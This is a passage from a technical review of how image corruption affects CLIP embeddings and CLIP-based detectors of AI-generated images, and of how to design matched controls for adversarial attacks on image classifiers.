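Embeddings can also move a long way while two groups of images stay distinct. At 112 pixels, the embeddings of Asperti's human and AI paintings had each moved by about half a unit, but the two groups remained largely separate in the projection. They mixed more at 48 pixels and substantially at 24.

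### Embeddings move closer together

In *Mint*, Bao, Deng and He (2025) studied how corruption rearranges the embeddings of a whole collection of images, rather than how similar each image stays to its original. They split the spread of the embeddings into two parts. Between-class variance is the average squared distance from each class's mean embedding to the overall mean, and within-class variance is the average squared distance from the images to their own class's mean. A classifier works better when between-class variance is large and within-class variance is small.

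The variance within classes and the variance between classes both shrank as corruption grew more severe. Bao and colleagues call this variance collapse. For example, the embeddings of cat pictures become more like each other, but also more like those of truck pictures. Bao and colleagues compared both variances with accuracy across 76 conditions (15 corruptions at five severities, plus the clean images).

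| Encoder and corrupted collection | Correlation of accuracy with between-class variance | With within-class variance |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| ViT-L/14, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.78 |

*Uniformity First* (Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami, 2025) found the same bunching with a measure that ignores classes. It averaged $e^{-\lVert z_1 - z_2\rVert^2}$ over pairs of images, so a score of 1 means that all the embeddings coincide. For a CLIP-type ViT-B/16 trained on a public collection, the score rose from 0.513 on clean ImageNet photographs to an average of 0.715 at the highest corruption severity. If all pairs were equally far apart, these scores would correspond to cosines of 0.67 and 0.83 between different photographs. By this estimate, two unrelated clean photographs are about as similar as one of Asperti's AI paintings and its 24-pixel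 copy, though the encoders and pictures differ.

Embeddings do not always bunch together when accuracy is low. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that ordinary classifiers find hard, the same encoder's accuracy fell from 67 to 33 per cent, but the bunching score rose only to 0.538. Corruption seems to affect the embeddings differently from a natural shift in the images.

Bao and colleagues explain the collapse with a simplified model of two classes. Each embedding begins as four parts: a class signal, $\mu$ or $-\mu$; irrelevant content such as the background, with $d_{\text{irr}}$ dimensions; a shift $s\delta$ that is the same for every corrupted image; and random noise of strength $s$ in $d_{\text{noise}}$ dimensions. Here $s$ is the severity. The encoder then scales the whole vector to length one, so whatever the corruption adds takes up room that the class signal had before.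 In a large collection, the variances approach

$$V_{\text{between}} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{Z^2}, \qquad V_{\text{within}} = \frac{d_{\text{irr}} + s^2 d_{\text{noise}}}{Z^2}$$

$$Z^2 = \lVert\mu\rVert^2 + d_{\text{irr}} + s^2\left(\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + d_{\text{noise}}\right)$$

For example, let $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 = 1$, $d_{\text{irr}} = 4$, $\lVert\delta\rVert^2 = 4$ and $d_{\text{noise}} = 1$. As severity rises from 0 to 1 to 2, the between-class variance falls from 0.20 to 0.10 to 0.04, and the within-class variance from 0.80 to 0.50 to 0.32. Between-class variance always falls in this model, but within-class variance falls only if the shared shift is large enough relative to the noise. Since both fell in the experiments, Bao and colleagues infer that common corruptions add a large shared shift.

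The model also gives a reason to doubt that the shrinking itself causes the errors. Dividing every embedding by the same $Z$ reduces all the similarity scores by the same factor, so their order stays the same. A label changes only if the shared shift favours one class text over another, or if noise outweighs the class signal. The collapse could therefore be a good indicator of damage even if it doesn't cause the errors.

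The best evidence that between-class variance affects accuracy comes from Mint, a method by Bao and colleagues that adjusts the encoder's normalization layers as test images arrive in order to raise that variance. Mint has no true labels, so it uses CLIP's own predictions instead. At the highest severity, it raised ViT-L/14's average accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs from 39.6 to 47.0 per cent. Accuracy rose from 42.2 to 54.6 per cent under JPEG compression and from 34.6 to 39.6 per cent under defocus blur. But Mint also moves the text embeddings towards the average embeddings of the images, and its changes to the normalization layers may reduce the shared shift, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the higher variance.

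If a shared shift caused most of the harm, removing it should restore most of the accuracy. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried to remove the noise direction from SigLIP's embeddings but recovered very little accuracy. This suggests that the content was lost or scrambled, at least for that model and that corruption. Neither Bao and colleagues nor Adachi and colleagues measured whether image embeddings bunch together under an adversarial attack.

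### Traces of compression and cameras

Adachi and colleagues also tested whether CLIP could identify the type of corruption in an image, using the text "a photo corrupted by" followed by each of the 15 corruption types. It was correct for 23.5 per cent of images, compared with 6.7 per cent for guessing. This could suggest that the embedding contains little information about image quality.

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found a great deal of information about how an image was processed in its embedding. They compressed each photograph at one of six JPEG levels, chosen at random, then trained a linear classifier to recover the level from the frozen embedding. For some encoders of CLIP's type, the classifier was right more than 80 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent for guessing. The same method also recovered the amount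 of sharpening and resizing. Many of these changes are too slight for people to notice, and comparing the image embedding with CLIP's text embeddings does not reveal them.

Such traces can affect which images CLIP treats as similar. Ramos and colleagues classified each test image by its nearest neighbours among labelled training images, and varied which training images shared the test image's compression level. Accuracy fell markedly for the sensitive encoders when only images of the wrong classes shared that level, because images with the same compression replaced images of the same object among the nearest neighbours. The trace helped classification when only images of the right class shared the level. When the researchers assigned compression levels at random, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than with uniform compression.

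The last result explains how a model can pass an ordinary robustness test and still be sensitive to compression. A processing trace does much harm only when it correlates with one of the classes. An edit that changes an image's processing history could exploit such a correlation without making the picture look worse. Ramos and colleagues suspect that sensitivity to these traces also makes CLIP useful for detecting deepfakes.

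The type of camera also affects CLIP's embeddings. For the 336-pixel ViT-L/14, 70 per cent of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same kind of camera, smartphone or other, compared with 53 per cent for a transformer trained on ImageNet labels. People may photograph different things with their phones, so Ramos and colleagues also tested 730 pairs of pictures, each showing the same scene taken with a smartphone and an older digital camera. They used one picture from each pair to search a collection for the other. One encoder found the match almost every time when the rest of the collection came from the same kind of camera as the match, but less than 85 per cent of the time when it came from the same kind as the search picture.

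CLIP-type encoders were the most sensitive of the 47 in the study, and self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels or captions, were the least. Self-supervised training usually includes heavy random cropping and colour changes, which CLIP's training lacks. Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-type model with and without these changes and found weaker traces in the version trained with them, but they say they cannot definitively identify the cause in the released models.

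### Tracing a changed prediction to pixels

Chen and colleagues worked backward from the prediction to the image. They used an attribution method called integrated gradients, which fades the original image into the compressed one in 50 steps. At each step, it computes how sensitive the loss is to each pixel, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that CLIP gives the correct class. It then multiplies each sensitivity by the pixel's change at that step and adds up the results over all the steps to get each pixel's share of the total change in loss.

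The integrated gradients add up to the loss on the compressed image minus the loss on the original, so their total adds no information beyond what two runs of the model would give. For a picture of a truck, compression at quality 75 lowered ResNet-50's probability for "truck" from 0.0900 to 0.0401. The loss therefore rose by $\ln(0.0900/0.0401) \approx 0.81$, and the integrated gradients also add up to 0.81.

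The method also locates the pixels with large shares. With ResNet-50, these pixels clustered in a few regions of the image, while with ViT-B/32 they spread over the whole image in a grid pattern. Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to the encoder's architecture.

These maps are weaker evidence about cause than they appear, because the path chosen between the two images affects how the total is divided among pixels, though not the total itself. For example, the function $F = x_1x_2$ goes from 0 to 1 as both inputs go from 0 to 1. Along a straight line, each input gets half the credit, but if $x_1$ changes first, $x_2$ gets all of it. Chen and colleagues used the straight line, which passes through blends of the two pictures that no compression program would produce.

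A map also doesn't show whether a region matters because it lost texture, gained a block edge or changed colour, since compression does all of these at once. To test whether the highlighted region caused the label to change, an experimenter could restore its original pixels and see whether the old label returns, then do the same with a region of the same size elsewhere.

The few published examples do not all show harm. In both pictures of a ship, compression at quality 25 raised the probability of the correct answer from 0.09 to 0.25 with ResNet-50 and from 0.08 to 0.31 with ViT-B/32.

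## CLIP-based detectors of AI-generated images on degraded images

Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP*, described their best CLIP-based detectors as "basically insensitive" to resizing and to JPEG and WebP compression. Later studies found much larger drops in performance on degraded images, in some cases with the same encoder.

### What training on degraded images contributed

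Cozzolino and colleagues used an image generator to make a fake counterpart to each real photograph from its caption. They then trained a linear support vector machine, which separates two groups with the widest possible margin, on CLIP embeddings of the pairs. Their largest standard training set held 10,000 real and 10,000 fake images, compared with 360,000 of each for the detector by Ojha and colleagues. They trained one version on unaltered images and another on a set that included compressed and resized images.

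The claim of insensitivity comes from a test on images from six generators. The images were compressed at JPEG qualities from 100 to 60 and resized to between 125 and 25 per cent of the original. The performance of the version trained on degraded images barely changed. The older detector's AUC fell by up to 0.10 under compression, and the detector became useless at a quarter of the original size.

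In a harder test that combined degradations, the researchers randomly cropped images from 18 generators and their real counterparts, resized them to 200 by 200 pixels and saved them at a random JPEG quality between 65 and 100.

| Detector | AUC, original images | AUC, degraded images | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ojha and colleagues | 0.841 | 0.718 | 0.123 |
| Cozzolino and colleagues, unaltered training images | 0.898 | 0.781 | 0.117 |
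| Cozzolino and colleagues, with degraded training images | 0.900 | 0.852 | 0.048 |

When trained without degraded images, the new detector lost almost as much performance as the old one. Adding degraded images to the training data removed more than half of that loss, so the robustness came largely from the training and not from CLIP alone.

However, Ojha and colleagues had also trained on blurred and compressed images, but not on resized ones. Part of the difference may be that training protects mainly against the operations it includes. Another result in the same comparison is consistent with this. A convolutional detector by Corvi and colleagues, trained with heavy degradation, lost no performance under JPEG compression but lost some under strong WebP compression, which its training had not included.

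A linear classifier on a frozen encoder can gain only so much from this training. If degradation moves an embedding by $d$, the detector's score before the sigmoid changes by

$$\Delta = w\cdot d$$

Training on degraded images keeps the score steady by favouring weights $w$ at nearly right angles to the usual directions of $d$, but it can't restore information that the encoder has lost. Ojha and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their test, in which blur and JPEG compression affected a ResNet-50 trained end to end less than their linear classifier. The ResNet-50 was still much worse at recognising fakes from unfamiliar types of generator. *Mixture of Low-rank Experts for Transferable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2024) repeated the comparison with blurs up to a sigma of 4 and JPEG qualities down to 30. Both detectors and the paper's own got worse as the damage increased, although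 all three had trained on blurred and compressed images.

### Cropping or resizing before the encoder

In the 2023 comparison, Cozzolino and colleagues also gave CLIP scaled-down whole images for their own detectors but crops at the original resolution for the older detector.

Many pictures in the test were about 1,024 pixels wide. Shrinking one to a quarter of its width leaves 256 pixels, but a detector that scales every image to 224 pixels would have discarded most of the lost detail anyway. The shrinking matters more for a detector that crops a window of 224 by 224 pixels. The window covers about 5 per cent of the original picture but 77 per cent of the shrunken one, so the encoder receives most of a scene instead of a patch of texture. Compression also affects the two detectors unequally, since a JPEG block is 8 pixels wide in the crop but 1.75 pixels wide in the scaled image.

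This probably explains some of the older detector's collapse, but a detector that resizes images in advance can still do worse on shrunken ones. When the researchers shrank only the fakes from Stable Diffusion XL to a quarter of their size, the AUC of their detector trained without degraded images fell from 0.874 to 0.805. The AUC of the version trained with degraded images rose slightly, from 0.901 to 0.916.

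The choice between resizing and cropping matters even on undamaged images. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) retrained the detector of Ojha and colleagues and got an average precision of 75.6 per cent with resizing and 68.4 per cent with cropping. Average precision, like AUC, does not depend on a threshold. To compute it, one ranks the images from highest score to lowest, notes at each fake what share of the images so far are fake, and averages those shares. With equal numbers of real and fake images, random scores give about 50 per cent.

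### Blur and compression favour different detectors

*DeeCLIP* (Keita, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) compares its detector with C2P-CLIP, an earlier detector that is also based on CLIP. DeeCLIP makes small trained adjustments to CLIP's encoder and combines the encoder's last layer with earlier layers, which carry more fine texture. The table gives each detector's average accuracy on 19 image collections, in per cent.

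| Images | C2P-CLIP | DeeCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.8 | 89.0 |
| JPEG quality 80 | 69.3 | 68.3 |
| JPEG quality 60 | 68.7 | 61.5 |
| Blur, sigma 1 | 55.4 | 86.4 |
| Blur, sigma 2 | 49.7 | 79.7 |
| Blur, sigma 3 | 55.6 | 69.8 |

A blur with a sigma of 1 costs DeeCLIP less than 3 points and C2P-CLIP 38. Under compression, C2P-CLIP is slightly ahead.

C2P-CLIP's blur scores may be unreliable, though. Its accuracy on one collection of diffusion images is 1.2 per cent. A detector that labelled every image real would score 50 per cent on a balanced collection, so this figure was probably calculated from the fakes alone. Seven of the 19 collections have similarly low figures at a sigma of 1, and six of those figures stay exactly the same at a sigma of 2, which may be a reporting error. If C2P-CLIP labelled every real photograph in those seven collections correctly, its average at a sigma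 of 1 would be about 72.5 per cent, and DeeCLIP's lead would shrink from 31 points to 14. The same correction would raise C2P-CLIP to about 80 per cent at JPEG quality 80, well ahead of DeeCLIP. With or without the correction, the two detectors have different weaknesses even though they share an encoder.

In tests from 2026, the ranking of detectors also depended on the kind of damage. The detector proposed in *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) had the best average over 14 degraded settings, at 92.1 per cent, but two rivals beat it at JPEG qualities below 80 and on images shrunk to half size. One of those rivals, GAPL, lost 15 per cent under a blur with a sigma of 2. *DailyBench* found that several strong detectors lost more than 10 per cent of their accuracy on images from newer generators when the blur had a sigma of 5.

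The 2023 detector of Ojha and colleagues now looks steady but not very accurate compared with newer detectors. *RA-Det* (2026) found it more stable under mild compression and blur than detectors based on pixel-level artefacts, but less accurate throughout than RA-Det's own method. In *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, its accuracy fell from 74.7 per cent at JPEG quality 100 to 70.6 at quality 50 and 64.8 at quality 30. GAPL fell further, from 91.3 to 74.7 per cent, but was still more accurate at quality 30. That paper's own method stayed accurate even under heavy compression, falling only from 92.8 to 90.4 per cent.

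### Shifted thresholds and lost rankings

Li and colleagues compared 11 detectors on 25 collections under three kinds of damage: JPEG at quality 50, weak Gaussian noise, and shrinking to half size followed by enlargement. They reported real and fake images separately, which reveals much more than a single accuracy. For the CLIP-based detector, the averages in per cent were:

| Treatment | Real images correct | Fakes correct | Mean of the two | Average precision |
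|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 71.5 | 72.4 | 75.6 |
| JPEG quality 50 | 91.1 | 33.0 | 62.1 | 71.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 78.3 | 58.7 | 68.5 | 72.2 |
| Halved and enlarged | 77.0 | 66.6 | 71.8 | 75.0 |

After compression, the detector misses two thirds of the fakes, but its average precision drops by only 4 points because it still mostly ranks fakes above real images. The scores of both real and fake images have moved towards "real", so a lower threshold would recover many of the missed fakes. To set one, the operator would have to know that the images had been compressed or have similar examples.

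Other detectors also lost the ability to rank fakes above real images. SAFE, which had the highest accuracy on undamaged images, went from catching 63 per cent of fakes to none under compression, and its average precision fell from 82.6 to 48.7 per cent, about what random scores give. This is why Li and colleagues counted the CLIP-based detector among the best compromises, although three of the others had clearly higher average precision on undamaged images and a fourth nearly matched it.

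The choice of measure explains some contradictory descriptions of the same detector. Gye, Ko and colleagues (2025) judged the detector of Ojha and colleagues robust to JPEG compression in *SFLD*. On undamaged images, that detector already classified 98.4 per cent of real photographs correctly but only 73.4 per cent of fakes, so even a modest shift towards "real" makes it miss many more fakes while mostly preserving its ranking of the images.

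A detector can also get worse with almost no change in accuracy. On images from commercial generators, the combined degradation lowered the AUC of the detector that Cozzolino and colleagues trained without degraded images from 0.805 to 0.730, but its accuracy only fell from 52.6 to 52.4 per cent. Its threshold was so badly placed that accuracy was already too low to fall much further.

Results can also differ between two tests of the same detector design on the same benchmark. At JPEG quality 50, Li and colleagues measured a loss of about 10 points for the CLIP-based detector, while *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* reports about 4. The second test used the original weights and 20 of the benchmark's 25 collections. Li and colleagues used all 25, after retraining the classifier on images from the generators ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4.

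### Degrading only the fakes

The shift towards "real" lowers AUC much more when an experimenter degrades only the fakes, as in the earlier example with four real photographs and four fakes. This one-sided test suits cases where someone is disguising a fake, while a two-sided test, which degrades the real photographs too, suits a website that compresses every upload.

Papers do not always state clearly which test was run, but it can sometimes be inferred from the published scores. In Nebioglu and colleagues' inpainting study, the CLIP-based detector's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 4 per cent of real photographs under blur, compression and the editing attack. This constant rate suggests that the researchers altered only the fakes.

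Cozzolino and colleagues tested detectors by altering only the fake images or only the real ones. First they shrank the fakes to a quarter of their size, which removed regular patterns that the generators had left. The AUC of Corvi and colleagues' detector fell from 1.00 to between 0.42 and 0.46. Then they passed only the real photographs through a generator's autoencoder, which added such patterns without visibly changing the pictures. The same detector's AUC fell to between 0.68 and 0.80. The AUC of their own detector, when trained with degraded images, changed by less than 0.03 in the first test and fell by at most about 0.06 in the second. They took this as evidence that CLIP-based detectors rely on more than the low-level traces that earlier detectors used.

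### The JPEG confound

Besides removing detail, JPEG compression can make a fake look more real to a detector that has learned to associate compression traces with real photographs. Training sets often contain real photographs as JPEG files and generated images as lossless PNG files, so a detector can do well in training by recognising these traces, without learning anything about image generation.

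Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Fake or JPEG?* using GenImage, a large collection of ImageNet photographs and images from eight generators. Most of the photographs had a JPEG quality of 96, while the generated images were uncompressed. The researchers trained ResNet-50 detectors on GenImage and then compressed the generated test images. Even at quality 95, the detectors classified many more of these images as real.

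That result is weak evidence on its own, because compression might have destroyed the generators' traces. Real photographs contain no such traces, so a further test used photographs of faces that had been stored without compression. One detector correctly labelled 80.5 per cent of them as real when they were PNG files, 94.8 per cent after JPEG compression at quality 95, and all of them at quality 60. The JPEG traces themselves therefore seem to have counted as evidence of a real photograph. However, some false alarms may have come from fine texture that resembled a generator's output, which compression would also smooth.

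The retraining experiment by Grommelt and colleagues is stronger evidence. They retrained the detectors on real and generated images that all had a JPEG quality of 96. Average accuracy rose from 53.9 to 67.2 per cent on test images at quality 95, but only from 50.6 to 55.1 per cent at quality 60, so training on images of the same JPEG quality did not make the detectors robust to heavy compression.

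Image size was a second confound. Each generator produces images of one or a few fixed sizes, while photographs vary, and the detectors did worse on photographs that were the same size as the fakes they were trained on. Controlling for both size and compression raised the ResNet-50 detectors' average accuracy across generators from 71.7 to 82.7 per cent, even though the researchers had discarded more than three quarters of the training images.

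They did not test CLIP, but there is good reason to suspect that the confound affects CLIP-based detectors too. Ramos and colleagues could predict an image's JPEG level from the embeddings of CLIP-type encoders with a linear classifier, and these detectors often use a linear classifier too. Grommelt and colleagues also list the test collection of Ojha and colleagues among those with JPEG photographs and PNG fakes. The ProGAN collection, which is used to train many detectors, including that of Ojha and colleagues, stores its photographs as PNG files too, but most of them were JPEGs before, and converting a file to PNG preserves the traces of JPEG compression. Random compression during training reduces the difference but doesn't remove it, because many of the photographs are then compressed for the second time and the fakes only for the first.

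The results of Li and colleagues fit this suspicion. Compression raised the CLIP-based detector's accuracy on real images from 73.3 to 91.1 per cent, the same pattern as with the photographs of faces. Cozzolino and colleagues' comparison of training sets also fits. Training on real photographs from LSUN and fakes from ProGAN gave an AUC of 0.447 on commercial generators, slightly worse than guessing. Most LSUN images share one size and one JPEG quality, and adding compressed and resized training images raised the AUC to 0.675. LSUN also covers only a few kinds of subject, so file format may not be the whole explanation.

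The confound can even make compression appear to help. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) examined a method that scores how accurately a network can reconstruct an image. Compressing the original GenImage files at quality 50 raised the method's AUC by 0.022. When all the images were first saved as JPEGs at quality 95, the same compression raised it by only 0.011, and almost all of that increase came from one generator, BigGAN, whose small, enlarged images react unusually to compression.

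Some researchers now correct for the problem. *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* bases its 14 degraded settings on a version of GenImage with a uniform JPEG quality of 96. But *TextRich* (2026), a new collection of images containing text, again stores its fakes as PNG files and some of its real images as JPEGs. Its degradation test used the detector NPR, whose performance fell most under compression. NPR does not use CLIP, and Gye and colleagues found it vulnerable even to JPEG at quality 100. Compression at that setting is hardly visible, so the failure has little to do with poor image quality in the ordinary sense.

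### Ordinary degradation as a means of evasion

Someone who wants a fake to pass as real may not need a computed perturbation. In the tests by Li and colleagues, compression at quality 50 reduced the share of fakes caught to under 2 per cent for eight of the 11 detectors. The general degradation explanation holds here, because the damage was not tailored to any detector or image, and different kinds of damage had similar effects. NPR caught 42 per cent of undamaged fakes, but less than 1 per cent after compression and 6 per cent after noise. The CLIP-based detector also missed more fakes under all three treatments, but the effect was milder.

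Other failures depend more on the type of degradation. Corvi and colleagues' detector withstood JPEG compression down to quality 60 but could no longer recognise fakes shrunk to a quarter of their size. If a general loss of quality had caused this failure, strong compression should have done some harm too. The quality cue explanation fits better here, because shrinking removed the particular patterns that the detector used.

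*Take Fake as Real* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses ordinary degradations to attack detectors, including two based on CLIP, and finds that different detectors are weak to different kinds of degradation. The attack uses the detector's responses to choose the degradation, so it involves more than general degradation.

Ojha and colleagues doubted that robustness to extreme degradation matters much, because a picture becomes visibly blurry at a sigma of about 2 and few people would spoil a fake that badly to evade a detector. That is a fair point about blur, but compression that most viewers would never notice can defeat a detector. The ResNet-50 detector that Grommelt and colleagues trained on BigGAN images labelled every fake as real after compression at quality 95.

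## What a control has to rule out

An adversarial perturbation and ordinary JPEG compression can both make a detector miss a fake, so a miss alone does not show its cause. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) faced the same problem in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They showed people adversarial images for about a fifteenth of a second, and the people made more mistakes. The researchers noted that the perturbations might simply have degraded the pictures, and designed controls to test this.

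A matched control is a comparison image altered as much as the attacked one, but without the feature thought to make the attack work. A control that rules out one rival explanation may not rule out another, so choosing a control requires knowing what the rival explanations are.

### Three explanations and their predictions

The general degradation explanation is that an attack works by lowering image quality, so any equal loss of quality would do the same harm. The quality cue explanation is that the system relies on a trace left by image processing and the attack alters that trace, perhaps while improving the image. The directed perturbation explanation is that the attack works because its pattern is fitted to the model and the image.

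| Test | General degradation predicts | Quality cue predicts | Directed perturbation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally severe blur, noise or compression | Similar harm | Harm only if the change affects the same trace | Much less harm |
| The attack's own pattern, flipped or moved to another image | Similar harm | Similar harm if the trace survives | Much less harm |
| An edit that improves the image but alters the trace | No harm | Harm | No harm |
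| Which wrong answers appear | The same ones as for other degraded images | The class associated with the trace | The attacker's chosen class, in a targeted attack |

These explanations can be true together. Suppose a detector associates JPEG traces with real photographs, and an attacker uses its gradients to disguise a fake. The attack may produce a pattern that imitates the 8-pixel JPEG grid. The pattern is fitted to the model, but a flipped copy of it would still contain a grid and might work almost as well.

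Ordinary robustness tests are poor at revealing quality cues. Ramos and colleagues point out that these tests usually process all the training images the same way, so no processing trace correlates with a class.

### Why blur and JPEG are not enough

Blur and JPEG compression both remove fine detail, while many attacks add it. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) reports that CLIP is sensitive to added noise and that the perturbations from several common attacks look like noise. For those attacks, a system's tolerance of blur is only weak evidence that they do more than degrade the image. Tolerance of one kind of damage can be a poor predictor of tolerance of another. For example, the detector of Corvi and colleagues withstood JPEG compression but failed on fakes that had been shrunk.

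Average tolerance also says little about an attacker who picks the worst blur for each image. Suppose an experimenter tries $K$ blurs on $N$ images, and let $a_{ik}$ be 1 if the system labels image $i$ correctly under blur $k$ and 0 otherwise. The accuracy under the single most harmful blur and the accuracy when an attacker chooses separately for each image are

$$\min_k \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_{ik} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_k a_{ik}$$

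If ten blurs each cause errors on 10 per cent of the images, average accuracy across the blurs is always 90 per cent. The share of images classified correctly under every blur is also 90 per cent if the blurs all fail on the same images, but it is 35 per cent if their errors are independent and zero if each blur fails on a different tenth. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends this second, per-image figure for comparing attacks. It also shows how easily random testing misses rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure.

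An attacker can also optimise a blur instead of choosing one from a fixed list. Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) did this with motion blur against image classifiers in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*. Their basic method replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and uses the classifier's gradients to adjust the weights. Adjusting every pixel separately produced unnatural, noise-like images, so they made all pixels of the main object share one set of weights and all background pixels share another. The attack also tunes how far and in which direction the object and background appear to move. They report that it succeeded more often than common kinds of blur. *Blurring Fools the Network* (2020) similarly optimises the kernel, or table of weights, that defines a Gaussian blur.

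Both studies show that an attack can look like ordinary blur even though it is tuned to fool a model. The natural control for a tuned motion blur is a random motion blur of the same length, rather than a JPEG-compressed image. The studies predate CLIP, so they don't show how well it would withstand such attacks.

### The excess effect

The excess effect is the loss of performance under attack minus the loss under a matched control. For accuracy $A$,

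$$E = (A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{attack}}) - (A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{control}}) = A_{\text{control}} - A_{\text{attack}}$$

The clean accuracy cancels out, but it is still worth reporting because it shows how much performance the system could lose. The same formula works for AUC.

In an invented example, a classifier gets 90 per cent of clean images right and 30 per cent of attacked images, a drop of 60 points. The excess effect is the part of this drop beyond what the control causes, so its size depends on how severe the control is.

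| Control | Accuracy under control | Loss under control | Excess effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much milder than the attack | 86% | 4 points | 56 points |
| As severe as the attack | 42% | 48 points | 12 points |
| Harsher than the attack | 24% | 66 points | −6 points |

Nearly all of the loss seems to need a special explanation when the control is mild, but ordinary degradation accounts for four fifths of it when the control is matched. The negative value in the last row does not prove that the attack has no special effect, because the control did more damage to begin with.

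If harm grows with severity, a control milder than the attack exaggerates the attack's excess effect, and a harsher one understates it. A clearly harsher control can therefore still help when an exact match is impossible. If the attack does much more harm than that control, the general degradation explanation fails for that kind of damage.

### Kinds of control

| Control | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
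|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blur or compression | That the system fails on any noticeable damage | Other kinds of damage, and greater amounts |
| Random noise of equal size | That the size of the change is enough | Effects of the perturbation's texture |
| Images matched by a quality score | That lost quality, as scored, is enough | Damage that the score misses |
| Flipped or shuffled perturbation | That the size of the perturbation is enough; a flip also tests its texture | Traces that survive the flip or shuffle |
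| Sham run of the same processing | That side effects of the software cause the failure | Effects of the step that the sham run omits |
| Factorial design | That a different component causes the failure | Components that always change together |
| Dose-response test | That the result depends on one chosen severity | Other properties that change with the dose |
| Attack that raises measured quality | That the system fails because of lost quality, as scored | Quality cues and directed patterns |

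Random noise used as a control can easily be weaker than the attack. An attack that can change each colour value by at most 8 steps may change most values by the full 8. Noise drawn evenly from −8 to 8 obeys the same limit, but its root-mean-square size is only about 4.6. Adding or subtracting 8 at random for each value gives a fairer comparison.

Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image and checking that they succeed less often than an attack with full access to the model. If the noise succeeds more often, the attack is probably faulty and makes a defence look better than it is. The same test also shows whether the attack's success depends on the direction of its perturbation. For a comparison with ordinary degradation, each image should get a single random draw, because choosing the best of 10,000 is already a crude attack. *Cutting through buggy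 adversarial example defenses* (2024) lists the missing noise test among the flaws in the published evaluation of a defence called Sabre.

Elsayed and colleagues used a control that matches the perturbation more closely than noise does. They flipped each perturbation vertically before adding it to the image, which preserves its values and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. They had first squeezed the images' colour values into the range from 40 to 215, because values near black or white would have hit the ends of the scale and cut off different parts of the original and flipped perturbations. Shuffling the pixels of a perturbation is a weaker control because it also turns any smooth pattern into fine grain, which may partly average out when CLIP's preparation step shrinks the image.

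How well noise or a flipped perturbation works as a control depends on the attack. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* found that perturbations from DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack follow the edges in the picture. Noise is therefore a poor match for them. Flipping them moves them away from the edges, often into smooth areas, where people may notice them more easily.

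Elsayed and colleagues also tested whether the perturbation determined *which* mistake people made. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to answer either "dog" or "cat". Loss of image quality alone gives no reason to expect "dog" over "cat", but people chose the targeted class more often than chance. A similar test for zero-shot CLIP would compare how often attacked images and control images get the attacker's chosen label. With a thousand classes, ordinary damage would rarely produce that label unless CLIP often gives it to damaged images.

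A sham run puts an image through the same software but leaves out the step under study. Nebioglu and colleagues did this by passing real photographs through an autoencoder without generating any new content. They also used a factorial design, which switches the components of an edit on and off separately. They tested six of the eight combinations of three components: generated content, an autoencoder-processed background and a visible seam. Testing all eight would also show whether two components have a joint effect that neither has alone.

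A dose-response test repeats the attack and the control at several strengths. It shows how strong each must be to cause the same harm, as well as how much harm each does at a given strength. If noise must be 20 times as large as the attack to cause the same loss, a small error in matching their strengths can't explain the difference. Carlini and colleagues also suggest checking that the attack succeeds more often as the limit on pixel changes rises, and that very strong distortion brings accuracy down to guessing, since a limit of half the colour scale lets an attacker turn any picture plain grey.

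If an attack stops working after someone blurs or trims it, an attacker who expected that treatment might still have succeeded. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited how far an attack could change any single colour value. When they applied the limit during optimisation, the attack kept up to 88 percentage points more of its success than when they trimmed the finished perturbation.

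### The block-edge control

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) measured how much image classifiers rely on shape by cutting pictures into a grid and shuffling the patches. Shuffling breaks up shapes, but it also creates sharp edges between patches that don't belong together. A network might fail because of those edges rather than the loss of shape.

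To test this, the researchers copied a strip two pixels wide along every patch border in the shuffled picture and pasted these strips onto the original. The result has the grid lines but keeps every patch in place. The scores in the table are for a grid of eight by eight patches and appear to be shares of the accuracy on unaltered images.

| Model | Grid lines only | Full shuffle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
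| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.540 | 0.069 | 0.471 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.554 | 0.344 | 0.210 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 0.911 | 0.347 | 0.564 |

The full shuffle does more harm than the grid lines alone in every case, so Burgert and colleagues are right that the edges alone don't explain the failures. But their further claim, that disrupted spatial structure is the main cause, doesn't hold equally well for all three models. The grid lines alone cause about two thirds of the loss for the ResNet-50 with modern training (0.446 out of 0.656), but only about a seventh for ConvNeXt V2.

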